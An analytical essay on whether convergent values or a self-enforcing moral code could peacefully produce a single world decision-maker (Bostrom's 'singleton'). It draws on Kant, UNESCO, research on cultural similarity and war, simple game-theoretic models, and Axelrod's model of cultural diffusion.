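# Convergence of values and culture as a peaceful route to a single world decision-maker

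## The claim that shared values could unite the world

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. In his definition, the agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within its reach.

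The concept of a singleton is broader than world government. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to stop, or the world state described by the political scientist Alexander Wendt, which has a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races that leave every party worse off and that no party can safely quit alone. A singleton need not make people alike. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, whose citizens pursue many different goals, and he says a machine singleton might go almost unnoticed in daily life while it enforced a few background conditions such as security.

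Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. His historical reason is that social organization has grown from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. That trend doesn't show how the smaller units came to merge. In many of his scenarios, one party gains a decisive technological lead and stops the rest from catching up. He also warned that trying to create a singleton by force, against opponents with significant power, could be costly and dangerous. A route that avoids such a fight would therefore be attractive.

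### Two mechanisms with no victor

Bostrom suggested that all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures might come to accept fundamentally the same values or goals, a possibility he called "convergent evolution". If they did, the shared values and everyone who held them would together form an "agency" in his broad sense of the word. That agency would be a singleton, meaning a single world decision-maker, though it would need no capital city and perhaps no officials. Bostrom gave the idea two sentences in a seven-page note and offered no evidence that values would converge in this way.

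In convergent evolution, separate lineages arrive at the same trait, as several did with flight. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill on whether humanity will come to agree about the good, compares how people might home in on a very good future to how natural selection homed in on wings, but argues against expecting most people to do so. Strictly, convergence implies that societies reach the same values separately, each for its own reasons. Societies can also grow alike by copying, in which case their values depend on whom they copied.

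Bostrom's other mechanism is the universal spread of a self-enforcing moral code. Followers of such a code favour one another and sanction outsiders, so joining becomes advantageous once enough others have joined. He attaches conditions to this one: enough agents must accept the code to begin with, monitoring and enforcement must be feasible, and the code must be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society. A rule about which hand to eat with, for example, could spread worldwide without creating a singleton, because it prescribes too little.

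Following the code requires less of people than sharing values does, since someone who thinks the rules foolish can still follow them for the benefits. In either case, the result must meet the condition given in an entry Pablo created on the Effective Altruism Forum, that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent.

### Earlier versions of the hope

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that nature separates peoples by language and religion, and that these differences bring mutual hatred and pretexts for war, but that growing culture and closer contact lead to greater unity in principles and to agreement in peace. He did not expect a world government to follow. He thought reason requires states to give up their lawless freedom and form a state of nations that would ultimately include the whole world, but that states do not want this. The Open Book Publishers translation calls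 the remaining option a "negative surrogate", an alliance that averts war and spreads, but is in constant danger that hostile passions will break loose again.

After the Second World War, the founders of UNESCO, the United Nations organization for education, science and culture, wrote a stronger version of this claim into its constitution. They held that a peace based only on political and economic arrangements between governments would not win the lasting support of the world's peoples, so peace must rest on the "intellectual and moral solidarity of mankind". The biologist Julian Huxley, UNESCO's first director-general, set out what that solidarity should consist of in *UNESCO Its Purpose and Its Philosophy* (1946), where he proposed a "scientific world humanism" based on the theory of evolution. He wrote that in human history a conscious struggle between ideas and values was increasingly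 replacing natural selection.

Huxley also thought UNESCO could not take its outlook from Islam, Catholicism, Marxism or free-enterprise capitalism, partly for the practical reason that large groups would turn hostile and some nations might withdraw. An outlook that everyone can accept has to leave out much of what people believe. Even a thin humanism has a particular origin, and its values can look universal mainly to the people who have been spreading them. The historical article *UNESCO and the (One) World of Julian Huxley* describes how UNESCO's early delegates presented world citizenship as the next stage after tribe and nation, and it connects Huxley's cosmopolitanism with a nineteenth-century vision of progress and with imperial policies.

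### The argument in four premises

Bostrom's two sentences on common values compress an argument of several steps. The convergence route is the formation of a singleton because people or societies come to hold the same values, and not because one power defeats the rest. It depends on four premises:

1. Values are converging, or will converge.
2. The convergence reaches the goals that matter for world decisions.
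3. Shared goals yield one agency that is able to decide and enforce.
4. All this happens by consent, and it lasts.

Any one of these premises could be false even if the others are true. Kant believed something close to premise 1 but still expected states to refuse the consent that premise 4 requires.

Premise 1 concerns value convergence, in which the values of different societies become more alike over time. This is easy to confuse with a value shift, which is a change in the average. If people in two countries both become more accepting of divorce, but opinion moves faster in the country that was already more accepting, average acceptance rises while the gap between the countries widens. Forethought cites the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey programme, as evidence of a general move towards "self-expression" values as societies grow richer and more knowledge-based.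 This trend does not show whether the gaps between societies are closing.

Three forces might make values more alike across societies. Cultural globalization brings societies into contact through trade, media and migration. The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog Overcoming Bias that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have already given way to a few hundred national cultures, and then to one dominant elite culture. Moral reasoning might lead people from different starting points to the same conclusions once they have corrected their mistakes. AI systems might also make beliefs and values more alike, either because many people consult the same few models or because the models help people reason better.

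### Four kinds of likeness

Whether premise 2 holds depends on what becomes alike. The political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished several senses of "culture" in a text that Nawaat published as *Cultures in the 21st century conflicts and convergences* (2005). The word can mean a society's products, such as its art and popular music, its entire way of life, or its people's beliefs, values and attitudes. He also pointed to the groups people identify with. For the convergence route, it helps to divide culture slightly differently, into products and habits, factual beliefs, values, and loyalties.

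Huntington's essay *The West* argues against the notion that Western culture is becoming the world's culture. Drinking Coca-Cola does not make Russians think like Americans, he wrote, and eating sushi has not made Americans think like the Japanese. Goods and fads have always crossed borders without much altering the basic culture of the people who adopted them. Drinking Coca-Cola also gives a Russian no reason to change his loyalties, and he may still take Russia's side in every quarrel with the United States.

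Factual beliefs and values are harder to separate, because a dispute about facts often looks like a dispute about morals. Forethought gives the example of two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society. Better evidence could end that disagreement, but it wouldn't help if they expected the same consequences and ranked personal freedom and the preservation of life differently. So a world that came to agree on the facts would have fewer moral disputes than ours, but some might still be very hard to resolve.

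Loyalty depends on whom a person counts as "us". Huntington described people as identifying with villages, clans, regions and nations, and most broadly with civilizations, of which he counted about eight. UNESCO's early delegates imagined a similar series of loyalties that extended one level further, to humanity as a whole. Two peoples can hold the same values and still have different loyalties, as when both value devotion to family, faith and country but each is devoted to its own country.

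A singleton has to settle questions such as who may hold dangerous weapons, who pays, and who gets which territory. People can agree about honesty or the care of children and still disagree about these. Agreement on the most urgent tasks may not be enough either. Forethought describes two hypothetical moral views that each list improvements to the world in order of priority. Both lists might begin with easily curable diseases and go on to extreme poverty, but further down, perhaps very far from today's world, the points of agreement could run out. Moorhouse and MacAskill are asking for agreement on what a nearly ideal future looks like, which is more than a singleton would need. Bostrom's comparison with a liberal democracy suggests why, since its citizens disagree about most things but share the institutions through which they decide. But his agency of common values comes with no institutions,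 so people would have to settle through shared values alone what a parliament or a court settles elsewhere.

### From agreement to agency

Bostrom's account is least developed on common values. He stated what must hold before a moral code amounts to a singleton, but he gave no comparable conditions for common values and simply counted the values and their holders as an agency. His own definition requires more than that. If everyone held the same goals, nobody would want to overthrow the order that served them, which would partly meet the requirement that a singleton be able to prevent internal threats. But taxation would still require someone to set the rate and some way of dealing with people who do not pay. Forethought makes the more general point that even if the same moral view motivates nearly everyone, society could collectively fail to bring about what that view recommends.

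There may already be a partial example of coordination without a centre. In Overcoming Bias' *The World Forager Elite*, Hanson asks why regulation is so similar across dozens of countries that might gain by regulating differently. His examples include aviation, the radio spectrum and human cloning, where China followed the consensus although many people had expected it not to. He adds that in early 2020 public health authorities had planned to treat the new virus like earlier ones, until elites around the world talked, changed their minds and got most governments to adopt lockdowns and masks. Hanson argues that elites form a consensus by something like gossip, without central command, and that regulators follow it because they take far more blame for a failure if they have deviated.

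Hanson offers this as an interpretation, supported by examples but no systematic comparison of countries. Readers of the blog objected that rules drift towards best practice in any industry, or that accidents and lawsuits push politicians everywhere into similar responses. Hanson grants that major powers may have pressured other countries over nuclear power, and that the few countries able to pursue a new technology early set the standards that later ones inherit. Even if he is right, the arrangement resembles Bostrom's moral code more than Bostrom's common values, because regulators conform to avoid blame, whatever they privately think. They also cannot stop a government that is willing to accept blame for acting differently, so the arrangement lacks the power to prevent threats to itself.

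### What "peaceful" rules out

A peaceful route excludes conquest and coercion, including the threat of force. This rule is hard to apply to history, because values that people now hold sincerely may have spread under duress. Forethought collects several cases. The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a defining religious practice until it came under intense pressure from the US federal government. In 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain. Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after their defeat in the Second World War. In each case people conformed outwardly first, or at least under pressure, and conviction followed. Showing that two societies came to agree peacefully therefore requires knowing how their values spread, as well as survey evidence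 that they agree.

The self-enforcing code is a borderline case under the rule. Its followers give one another preferential treatment, and withholding a favour from an outsider is not coercion. But if the followers come to control most trade, credit and travel, outsiders will have little practical freedom to refuse the code. Bostrom's condition that enforcement be feasible also allows harsher measures than withholding favours.

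Whether manipulating people's beliefs counts as a peaceful route is disputed. Bostrom lists "mind-control technologies", along with artificial intelligence and better surveillance, among the technologies that might help a singleton to form. A ruler who changed what people want would not need to fight them. This could be called peaceful if peace is only the absence of violence, but not if peace requires consent, because the method removes people's capacity to refuse. Since Premise 4 includes consent, a singleton built on manipulation would still be a singleton, but not an example of the convergence route. The spread of what Forethought calls memetically potent ideas is a less clear case. These ideas are so catching that merely considering one makes a person highly likely to adopt it, and perhaps unable to abandon it afterwards. Such an idea could arise without anyone designing it, and each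 convert might sincerely say they had chosen it.

A singleton based only on agreement ends when enough of its members, or their children, change their minds. Bostrom thought that a singleton might be perpetually stable, but the means he named were surveillance, mind control and other security technologies that would stop internal challengers from emerging. A population could agree to install these technologies, but might then find it very hard to withdraw its agreement.

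## Why shared values do not by themselves make one decision-maker

Suppose values have converged without force, so that people in every country give the same answers about family, honesty, freedom and religion. Premise 1 is then true, but the agreement may not cover the goals that matter for world decisions (premise 2) or produce an agency that can decide and enforce (premise 3). Bostrom's step from common values to an agency can fail if people each want the same thing for themselves, do not trust one another, or cannot combine many judgements into one consistent decision.

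### Francis, Charles and Milan

Kant knew that wanting the same thing can divide people. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he recalls that King Francis I of France pledged to want whatever Emperor Charles V wanted, when both wanted Milan. Kant used the example to argue that the desire for happiness cannot serve as a universal moral law, even though everyone has it. Each person desires his own happiness, he wrote, so if everyone acts on that desire the result is conflict, and any harmony is accidental.

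Philosophers now call a goal agent-neutral if it is the same state of the world whoever holds it, such as less disease anywhere. A goal is agent-relative if it refers to its holder, as in "my country should lead". If a French person and a German person both hold the second goal, replacing "my country" with the country's name gives "France should lead" and "Germany should lead", which cannot both come true.

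Many agent-relative goals do not cause conflict. For example, parents who each want their own children to thrive can usually all succeed. Rivalry arises only when the parties want something they cannot share, such as a city, a strait or first place. This is a problem for the convergence route because a singleton has to control several such things, including territory and tax revenue.

A questionnaire can easily miss the difference between sharing a value and being loyal to the same country. If everyone in two countries reports being very proud of their own country, the two get the same score for national pride. The main scales of the World Values Survey have this feature. One of them runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and societies near the traditional end tend to have high national pride and a nationalistic outlook. Two strongly nationalist societies can score close together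 because each puts itself first.

### Whether similar peoples fight less

*War and Relatedness* (Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2013) uses the example of two people in a room to explain when similar tastes lead to conflict. If there is one chicken sandwich and one ham sandwich, people with the same taste are more likely to want the same sandwich and fight over it. If they have to share a television, people with the same taste have less to fight about, because they can agree on a programme. A sandwich is a rival good, since whoever eats it leaves none for the other, while the television is a public good for the people in the room. So similarity should increase conflict over rival goods and reduce it over public goods.

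In one formal model, one state holds a prize, such as a port or a piece of land, and another state may challenge it. The prize is equally likely to be either of two types, and each state prefers one type. The states are equally strong, and war is destructive enough that a state will fight only for the type it prefers. War therefore breaks out only when both states prefer the type at stake. This happens half the time if the states always have the same preference and a quarter of the time if their preferences are independent, so in this model complete convergence of tastes doubles the risk of war.

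Spolaore and Wacziarg tested the idea on conflicts between 1816 and 2001. No surveys of national preferences go back to 1816, so they used common ancestry as a stand-in, assuming that populations which separated recently have inherited more similar preferences, through culture or biology. They measured ancestry by genetic distance, which shows how long ago two populations separated. It compares genes that natural selection does not affect, because these drift apart at a fairly steady rate. They matched 42 populations to the ethnic groups of 176 countries, which gave them more than 13,000 pairs of countries. Their conflict data came from the Correlates of War project, a database of military disputes between states. They counted a pair as having been in conflict if a dispute between the two ever reached at least the third level of a five-level hostility scale, on which the fifth level is a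 war with more than 1,000 battle deaths.

Closely related populations fought more. Only 5.65% of pairs were ever in conflict. Before any controls, an increase of one standard deviation in genetic distance was associated with a drop in the probability of conflict equal to about 69% of that average. Geography explained much of this association, because related peoples often live next to each other and neighbours have borders to dispute. Spolaore and Wacziarg therefore controlled for eight geographic measures, including shared borders, distance and access to a common sea, and two measures of colonial history. The drop shrank to 23.84% of the average, which would take a typical pair's probability of conflict from 5.65% to about 4.3%.

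Past conquests could also have mixed populations, making former enemies more closely related. To deal with this, the economists used the genetic distance between the peoples who lived in each territory in 1500 to predict modern distance, and the estimated effect rose to 36.79%. The relationship also held when they controlled for language, religion, trade, democracy, income and military strength, and when they looked only at pairs within Europe or only at the years after the Cold War.

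It is less clear that similar values explain the pattern. Spolaore and Wacziarg cite a study by Klaus Desmet and colleagues, which found that genetically closer European populations give more similar answers to 430 questions from the World Values Survey. But D'Amato and Russo (2025), in *Brave Old World*, note that some genetically close groups give very different answers. Disputes that are not about territory are also a problem for this explanation. They include attempts to change another country's regime or policies, which resemble the quarrel over the television more than the quarrel over the sandwich. On the rival-goods theory, related peoples should have fewer disputes of that kind, but Spolaore and Wacziarg report in a footnote that related peoples have more disputes of both kinds, territorial and non-territorial.

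In an earlier draft, Spolaore and Wacziarg proposed that related populations interact more and so develop more disputes over common issues, which does not require them to have the same tastes. The published version, *War and Relatedness* (2016), kept the rival-goods explanation and added that rulers have more reason to conquer people similar to their own, because a similar population will disagree less with them about government afterwards. If this is right, convergence could make a world state easier to create by conquest rather than peacefully.

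Researchers who measured culture more directly have mostly found that similar countries fight less. In *Cultural Distance and Interstate Conflicts*, Bove and Gokmen (2017) applied five measures of cultural distance to disputes since 1950. Two compare languages, two use Geert Hofstede's scales of national culture, and one uses the World Values Survey. In their main model, greater distance was associated with more conflict on all five measures, although the result for official languages was not statistically significant. The World Values Survey measure is the most relevant to convergence but also the weakest. It covered 4,568 yearly observations of country pairs, compared with about 200,000 for language, and Bove and Gokmen urge caution about the size of its effect. D'Amato and Russo object that recent survey answers may result from conflict, since a people that has lost a war may put more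 weight on vengeance or religion.

Which values two countries share may also matter. *Democratic or cultural peace?* (2019) combines the World Values Survey with data on disputes between states from 1981 to 2010. It looks at emancipative values, the political scientist Christian Welzel's term for values that put individual freedom and tolerance above obedience to the group. Pairs of states with similar scores had fewer disputes. Two democracies that both scored above average were also less likely to clash than two that differed or scored low. This suggests that sharing values does more to prevent disputes when the shared value is tolerance rather than obedience.

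Political institutions are a rival explanation for some of this peace. Errol Henderson's *The democratic peace through the lens of culture, 1820-1989* (1998) reports that a shared democratic political culture reduces conflict between two states, and that this effect outweighs those of ethnic, linguistic and religious factors. Bove and Gokmen review earlier studies that found a shared religion reduced the risk of war, while a shared language or ethnicity increased it.

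These findings are easier to reconcile if "similarity" covers several different things. Two peoples can share ancestry and want the same land while differing in religion, politics and what they expect of each other. The evidence does not support a general rule that similar peoples fight more or less than others. Even a firm finding that they fight less would not be enough for premise 3, because states at peace can still make their decisions separately. Norway and Sweden have not fought each other since 1814, yet Norway left their union in 1905.

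The television half of the example is more encouraging for the convergence route. Disputes over public goods arise mostly among people who already live under one government, because they must accept the same laws and policies. Similar values should make those disputes milder, and economists' models of how many nations the world will have rely on the same effect. Convergence may therefore help more with keeping a union together than with creating one.

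### Willing to join, afraid to go first

Suppose now that two states are not rivals and would both prefer a common authority to the present arrangement. Each has to decide whether to join, for example by putting its army under joint command. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side does best if both cooperate but does badly if it cooperates alone. The payoffs below, invented for illustration, show what one state receives.

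| This state's choice | The other state joins | The other state holds out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Join | 4 | 0 |
| Hold out | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best if they both join. A state that joins alone gives up its army and gets nothing in return. A state that holds out while the other joins gets a payoff of 3, because it faces a weaker neighbour but misses the full benefits of union.

Let p be the probability that the other state joins. Joining is worth 4p on average, and holding out is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Joining is better when 4p > 2 + p, that is, when p > 2/3. If each state thinks the other is 60% likely to join, each expects 2.4 from joining and 2.6 from holding out. Both therefore hold out and receive 2, though both would prefer the 4 they would have received if both had joined.

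The two states in this example do not disagree about anything. Both rank joint membership first, and both may know this, but each must also expect the other to act on that ranking. The other may be wondering whether the first state will do so.

Pretence makes this harder, because a government that plans to exploit its neighbours has good reason to claim that it shares their values. The claim by itself is therefore weak evidence. If 60% of the governments that profess the common values are sincere and the rest always hold out, p cannot rise above 0.6 even if every sincere government joins, so a sincere government does better to hold out.

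A union is also harder to form when it needs many members. If it works only when all ten other members join, and each is independently 95% likely to join, the chance that all ten join is about 60%. With the same payoffs, that is again too low.

Agent-neutral goals would greatly reduce the trust that states need. In the table, each state cares only about its own payoff. If each cared equally about both, it would weigh the total payoff, which is 8 when both join, 3 when only one does and 4 when neither does. Joining would then be worth 8p + 3(1 − p) and holding out 3p + 4(1 − p), so joining would be better if p exceeded 1/6. Partial concern would also help. If each state counted the other's payoff half as much as its own, the threshold would be 1/3. But even states with identical and wholly impartial goals would still need some trust, because the total is lower when only one joins than when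 neither does.

D'Amato and Russo's study suggests where such trust might come from. The two economists used a catalogue of about 2,500 folklore motifs, the building blocks of traditional stories, from 958 ethnic groups. They measured how similar the motifs were with a computer program and combined the results into a score for each pair of countries. In their interpretation, groups in long contact picked up each other's stories and also came to expect similar behaviour from each other. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of similarity reduced a pair's probability of conflict between 1816 and 2010 by about 34%.

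In *On the Historical Roots of Interstate Conflicts* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), D'Amato and Russo also found that countries with similar folklore were more likely to form alliances, join the same international organizations, trade with each other and end their conflicts by negotiation. They repeated the analysis using only motifs about matters such as promises, punishment, reputation and betrayal. Similarity in these motifs also went with less conflict, while similarity in motifs about war and armies had no statistically significant effect. This supports their emphasis on expectations, although the motifs about promises and similar matters overlap heavily with the full catalogue, so they may partly repeat the main result.

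Other things being equal, countries with close ancestry fought more, as Spolaore and Wacziarg had found, while countries with similar folklore fought less. Several pairs with close ancestry but very different folklore came into conflict repeatedly, including India and Pakistan, and Ethiopia and Somalia. The study cannot show directly what past populations expected of each other. It also assumes that ancient contact affects modern conflict only through the shared culture it left behind, but old trade routes or migrations might have other lasting effects.

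If D'Amato and Russo are right, convergence in the strict sense is poorly suited to producing trust, because societies that reached the same values separately could be alike without ever having dealt with one another.

### Consistent members, inconsistent group

Trust would bring the states into the same assembly, but agreement on values would not guarantee that their decisions there were consistent. In another invented example, three states are considering a ban on a new weapons technology. All accept that the world should ban it if, and only if, it is dangerous enough to restrict and inspectors could detect violations. They disagree only about the facts.

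| | Is it dangerous enough? | Could inspectors detect violations? | Should the world ban it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State B | Yes | No | No |
| State C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each state has applied the principle correctly. But the majority holds that the technology is dangerous enough, that inspectors could detect violations, and that the world should not ban it. A single person who held those views would contradict the principle everyone accepts.

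This is the discursive dilemma, which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have analysed. They proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent group view if it accepts every combination of individually consistent views, treats all members equally, and settles each proposition in the same way by looking only at members' views on that proposition.

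The three states could reach a consistent result in either of two ways. If they vote on the two factual questions and apply the principle to the answers, they will adopt the ban. If they vote only on the ban, they will reject it. Because the choice of method decides the outcome, State A has a reason to prefer the first and States B and C have a reason to prefer the second. Their shared values do not determine which method to use, so they also need a rule about procedure and someone to apply it.

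The dilemma would disappear if the states also agreed about the facts, and discussion among people who share values and evidence might often bring them close enough. But the states' beliefs would then have to converge as well as their values, on technical questions where experts often disagree and the evidence may be secret.

Even complete agreement about the facts does not help states settle on a decision when their goals are agent-relative, meaning that each wants something for itself. Suppose that three states must divide 90 units of tax revenue by majority vote, and each wants as much as possible. An equal split gives each 30, but A and B can outvote C and take 45 each. C then offers A 50 and keeps 40, which both prefer. B, left with nothing, offers C an even split of 45 each, and C accepts. Whatever the division, some majority can do better by voting for another, so the voting could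 continue forever. Real assemblies avoid this with fixed agendas, party discipline, constitutional limits and habits of fairness, because a shared value of "more for us" cannot prevent it.

A body whose rulings contradict each other, or change with each new coalition, could hardly act as a singleton.

### A code that enforces itself

Bostrom's moral code is the best answer to these obstacles. People do not need impartial goals to follow it, because doing so benefits even the selfish. They also do not need to trust one another's good intentions, as long as they can see who follows the code. Bostrom gives no equations, but a simple model of his idea shows when it could work.

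Let x be the share of the population that follows the code. Following it costs k, in effort or missed opportunities. A follower gains b in each dealing with another follower, so the average benefit is bx. Someone who doesn't follow the code gets no such benefit, and risks a penalty. Each follower they deal with detects them with probability q and imposes a sanction s, for an average loss of qsx. Following the code pays when

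bx − k > −qsx, or equivalently x > k/(b + qs).

With k = 1, b = 2, q = 0.5 and s = 4, the threshold is 1/(2 + 2), or 25%. If fewer people than that follow the code, followers do worse than everyone else and tend to give up. If more do, others gain by joining, and joining becomes more attractive as more people join, until everyone follows the code. If the chance of detection, q, falls to 0.1, the threshold rises to 1/(2 + 0.4), or about 42%.

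Getting the first quarter of the population to follow the code is difficult, because until then followers do worse than non-followers. When only 10% follow it, for example, a follower is worse off by 0.6. Convergence of values could help here, because people who sincerely believe in the code may follow it anyway. The route would then need only a committed minority, since self-interest would bring in everyone else. This is a much weaker requirement than universal agreement, and it may be the most plausible version of the convergence route. A powerful state could also supply the first quarter by forcing its subjects or allies to comply, but then the code would not spread peacefully.

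The model makes the code easier to sustain by assuming that people who do not follow it never receive its benefits, even if nobody detects them. If undetected cheats collect the benefits too, the threshold becomes k/(q(b + s)). With the original numbers and q = 0.5, it rises to about 33%. With q = 0.1, it rises to about 167%, so the code collapses no matter how many people follow it. Monitoring then matters far more than it does in the first formula. A world code for artificial intelligence or biological weapons, where hidden violations could be easy and profitable, might need very intrusive inspection.

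Sanctions also burden those who impose them, so a follower might prefer to keep trading with a violator and leave the punishment to others. The code can require followers to punish anyone who does this, but that adds to the burden of following it.

A code that prescribes enough to coordinate world society is also much harder to follow than a code of good manners. If this raises k from 1 to 3 in the first formula, the threshold rises from 25% to 75% with q = 0.5, and with q = 0.1 it exceeds 100%. So the codes that spread most easily may be those that prescribe the least. A demanding code could still succeed if its benefits were correspondingly larger.

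#### Two codes, two blocs

A self-enforcing code does not have to become universal. Suppose two incompatible codes each dominate one bloc, and people have 80% of their dealings within their own bloc. Followers of each code reward one another and sanction everyone else. With the original numbers, someone who keeps to the local code gains 1.6 from fellow followers, gives up 1 to follow it and loses 0.4 to sanctions from the other bloc, which leaves 0.2. Someone who switches to the foreign code gains 0.4, gives up 1 and loses 1.6 to sanctions at home, which leaves −2.2. Following neither code leaves −2. Nobody in either bloc has a reason to change, so both codes are stable.

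In this model, people do better to keep the local code than to switch whenever more than half of their dealings are within their bloc, even if the other code is better or they privately prefer it. If values and trade cluster by region, self-enforcement can therefore preserve a divided world as well as unite it. More contact between the blocs might change this, because members of the smaller bloc would gain by switching if most of their dealings came to be with the larger one, and a single code could then take over.

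Even under a universal code, an unforeseen question would eventually arise, such as who owns a newly accessible resource. The code's followers might then interpret it differently and start to sanction one another. The code could require everyone to accept the rulings of a particular court or assembly. That would solve the problem of aggregation and might produce a real singleton. But the followers would then have set up a government, even if nobody called it one, and would be relying on its procedures as well as on their moral agreement.

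### What convergence would have to deliver

Premises 2 and 3 require people to agree on quite specific things. When a common goal conflicts with their country's share of power, money or land, enough of them would have to put the goal first, or a code would have to penalize them for not doing so. They would also have to show this in ways that are hard to fake, such as opening military sites to inspection or handing over weapons before they have to. A declaration of shared principles gives little assurance because it is easy to make insincerely.

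To act as one decision-maker, societies that share values would also need a common procedure for making decisions, and the losers would have to accept its results. Willingness to accept them is itself a value, and it could spread from one society to another, but it is much narrower than agreement about the good life. Attitudes to divorce, religion and raising children could become identical everywhere without giving anyone a reason to accept a foreign majority's decision about their army.

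## How cultural contact makes societies more alike, and where it stops

Social scientists who expected values to converge, as premise 1 requires, mostly named trade, industry and communication as the causes. They disagreed about how, and each proposed mechanism leads to different predictions about which values should converge, in which countries, and how far. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) review the main theories in *Worldwide divergence of values*, then test them on international survey data.

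### Theories of convergence

In the older modernization theories, industrialization makes societies more alike. Factories and offices need literate, punctual workers who will move for a job, so people leave their villages and depend less on their relatives. As Jackson and Medvedev describe these theories, traditional culture breaks down, and "modern" class structures and values replace it. The theorists assumed a single path of development, with the Western democracies furthest along it, so they expected every society that industrialized to come to resemble those democracies, whatever its people had believed before.

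The political scientist Francis Fukuyama applied the argument to systems of government in his 1989 essay *The End of History?* He thought that fascism and communism had failed as alternatives to liberal democracy, and that no other doctrine with worldwide appeal remained to challenge it. In his account, systems of government compete, and people stop believing in the ones that fail. Fukuyama did not expect every country to become a successful democracy. His thesis required only that countries stop claiming to represent a higher form of society. It is about which governments people regard as legitimate, so it could be true even if people still disagreed about divorce or religion.

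Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who founded the World Values Survey, thought security was the main cause of changes in values. In his account, people who grow up with enough food and little fear of violence take survival for granted and care more about self-expression and autonomy, priorities he called postmaterialist. Values formed in youth tend to last, so a country changes mainly as secure generations replace insecure ones, often decades after it has become rich. Welzel added a political stage, in which emancipative values encourage participatory democracy. If Inglehart was right, globalization makes values more alike only where it makes poor countries rich. Even then, the gap in values may remain if rich countries grow richer at the same time.

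The sociologist John Meyer and his colleagues looked at states instead of individuals. *World Society and the Nation-State* (Meyer, Boli and colleagues, 1997) argues that nation-states take many of their features from worldwide models of what a state should be. International associations, scientists and professional experts spread these models. A government may set up an education ministry or adopt a constitution with a list of rights because proper states are expected to have them, even if local conditions give it little reason to. The paper illustrates this with an imaginary, newly discovered island, which would soon acquire ministries and a seat at the United Nations, and whose economy would soon be studied by economists using standard models.

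Meyer and colleagues expected some of this likeness to be superficial. They called the gap between the official model and practice "decoupling", as when a country makes schooling compulsory but has few teachers. States could therefore become very similar on paper while their citizens' values stayed far apart.

### Theories of lasting difference

The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt accepted that economic development changes societies but denied that it makes them Western. In his theory of "multiple modernities", each society modernizes along its own path, so a rich Japan need not resemble a rich France. John Tomlinson, a scholar of culture and globalization, argued that contact can also produce difference, because it may lead states in the developing world to build distinct national identities. This is compatible with world-society theory. The standard model of a state includes a flag, an anthem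 and a national history curriculum, and a government that copies the model has to fill it with content that sets its country apart.

Huntington expected the end of the Cold War to revive older divisions, based on the religions and languages of the major civilizations. His theory allows for a good deal of convergence, but only within each civilization.

| Theory | What repeated surveys should find |
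|---|---|
| Modernization | Differences between countries shrink as more of them industrialize, and averages move towards Western values |
| End of history | Support for liberal democracy rises in most countries, and support for rival systems falls |
| Postmaterialism | Countries with similar incomes hold similar values, and change is greatest among young people in newly rich countries |
| World society | Official goals such as schooling and equal rights win wide assent, while private values and practice vary |
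| Multiple modernities | Equally rich countries stay different, or become more so |
| Globalization as a source of national identity | National attachment grows as countries open to the world, especially in developing countries |
| Civilizations | Values become more alike within each civilization and less alike between them |

Some of these predictions are hard to tell apart. If South Korea and Taiwan came to hold similar values, Huntington could explain it by their Confucian heritage and Inglehart by their growing rich at about the same time. A fair test would have to compare equally rich countries with different religious traditions, and neighbours with similar traditions but unequal incomes.

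### Why copying can stop short of one culture

Theories of why cultural differences last usually rely on something that resists convergence, such as tradition, national pride or a government. In *The Complexity of Cooperation* (1997), the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked whether differences could survive without any such resistance, among people who only become more like their neighbours. *Small Worlds and Cultural Polarization* recounts that Robert Abelson and Frank Harary had already proved that social influence in certain networks must end in unanimity, which suggested that differences could not survive.

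Axelrod's basic model is a square grid of 100 sites, which can be thought of as villages. Each village has a culture made up of five features, such as language, religion or style of dress, and each feature can take any of ten traits. A culture is therefore a string of five digits. The computer assigns the digits at random and then repeats two steps:

1. Pick a village at random, and pick one of its neighbours to the north, south, east or west.
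2. Let the two interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they already agree. If they interact, the first village copies its neighbour's trait on one feature where they differ.

In Axelrod's example, one village has the culture 82330 and its southern neighbour has 67730. They agree on the last two digits, so they have a 40% chance of interacting. If they do, the first village might copy its neighbour's first digit and become 62330. The two now agree on three digits, so they have a 60% chance of interacting the next time the computer picks them.

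Two villages that share no traits cannot interact. At the start, this is true of about 59% of neighbouring pairs, because each of the five features differs with probability 0.9, and 0.9⁵ is about 0.59. Many of these pairs later come to share a trait when one village copies it from a third. But two neighbouring regions may each become uniform while still sharing no traits. Villages then have nothing new to copy within their own region and cannot copy across the border, so the map never changes again.

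In the run Axelrod describes most fully, the map stopped changing after about 81,000 events, with one large region and two small ones left. Over 100 runs of the same kind, the median number of final regions was three. Only 14% of the runs ended in a single culture, and 10% ended with more than six regions.

Axelrod then varied the number of features and traits. The table gives the average number of final regions, with ten runs for each combination.

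| Traits per feature | With 5 features | With 10 features | With 15 features |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

More cultures survived when each feature had more possible traits, but fewer survived when there were more features, because each extra feature gives two neighbours another chance to have something in common. With fifteen features of ten traits each, only about 21% of neighbouring pairs start with nothing in common, compared with about 71% with five features of fifteen traits each. Axelrod concluded that differences are hardest to resolve through social influence when there are few issues and many possible positions on each.

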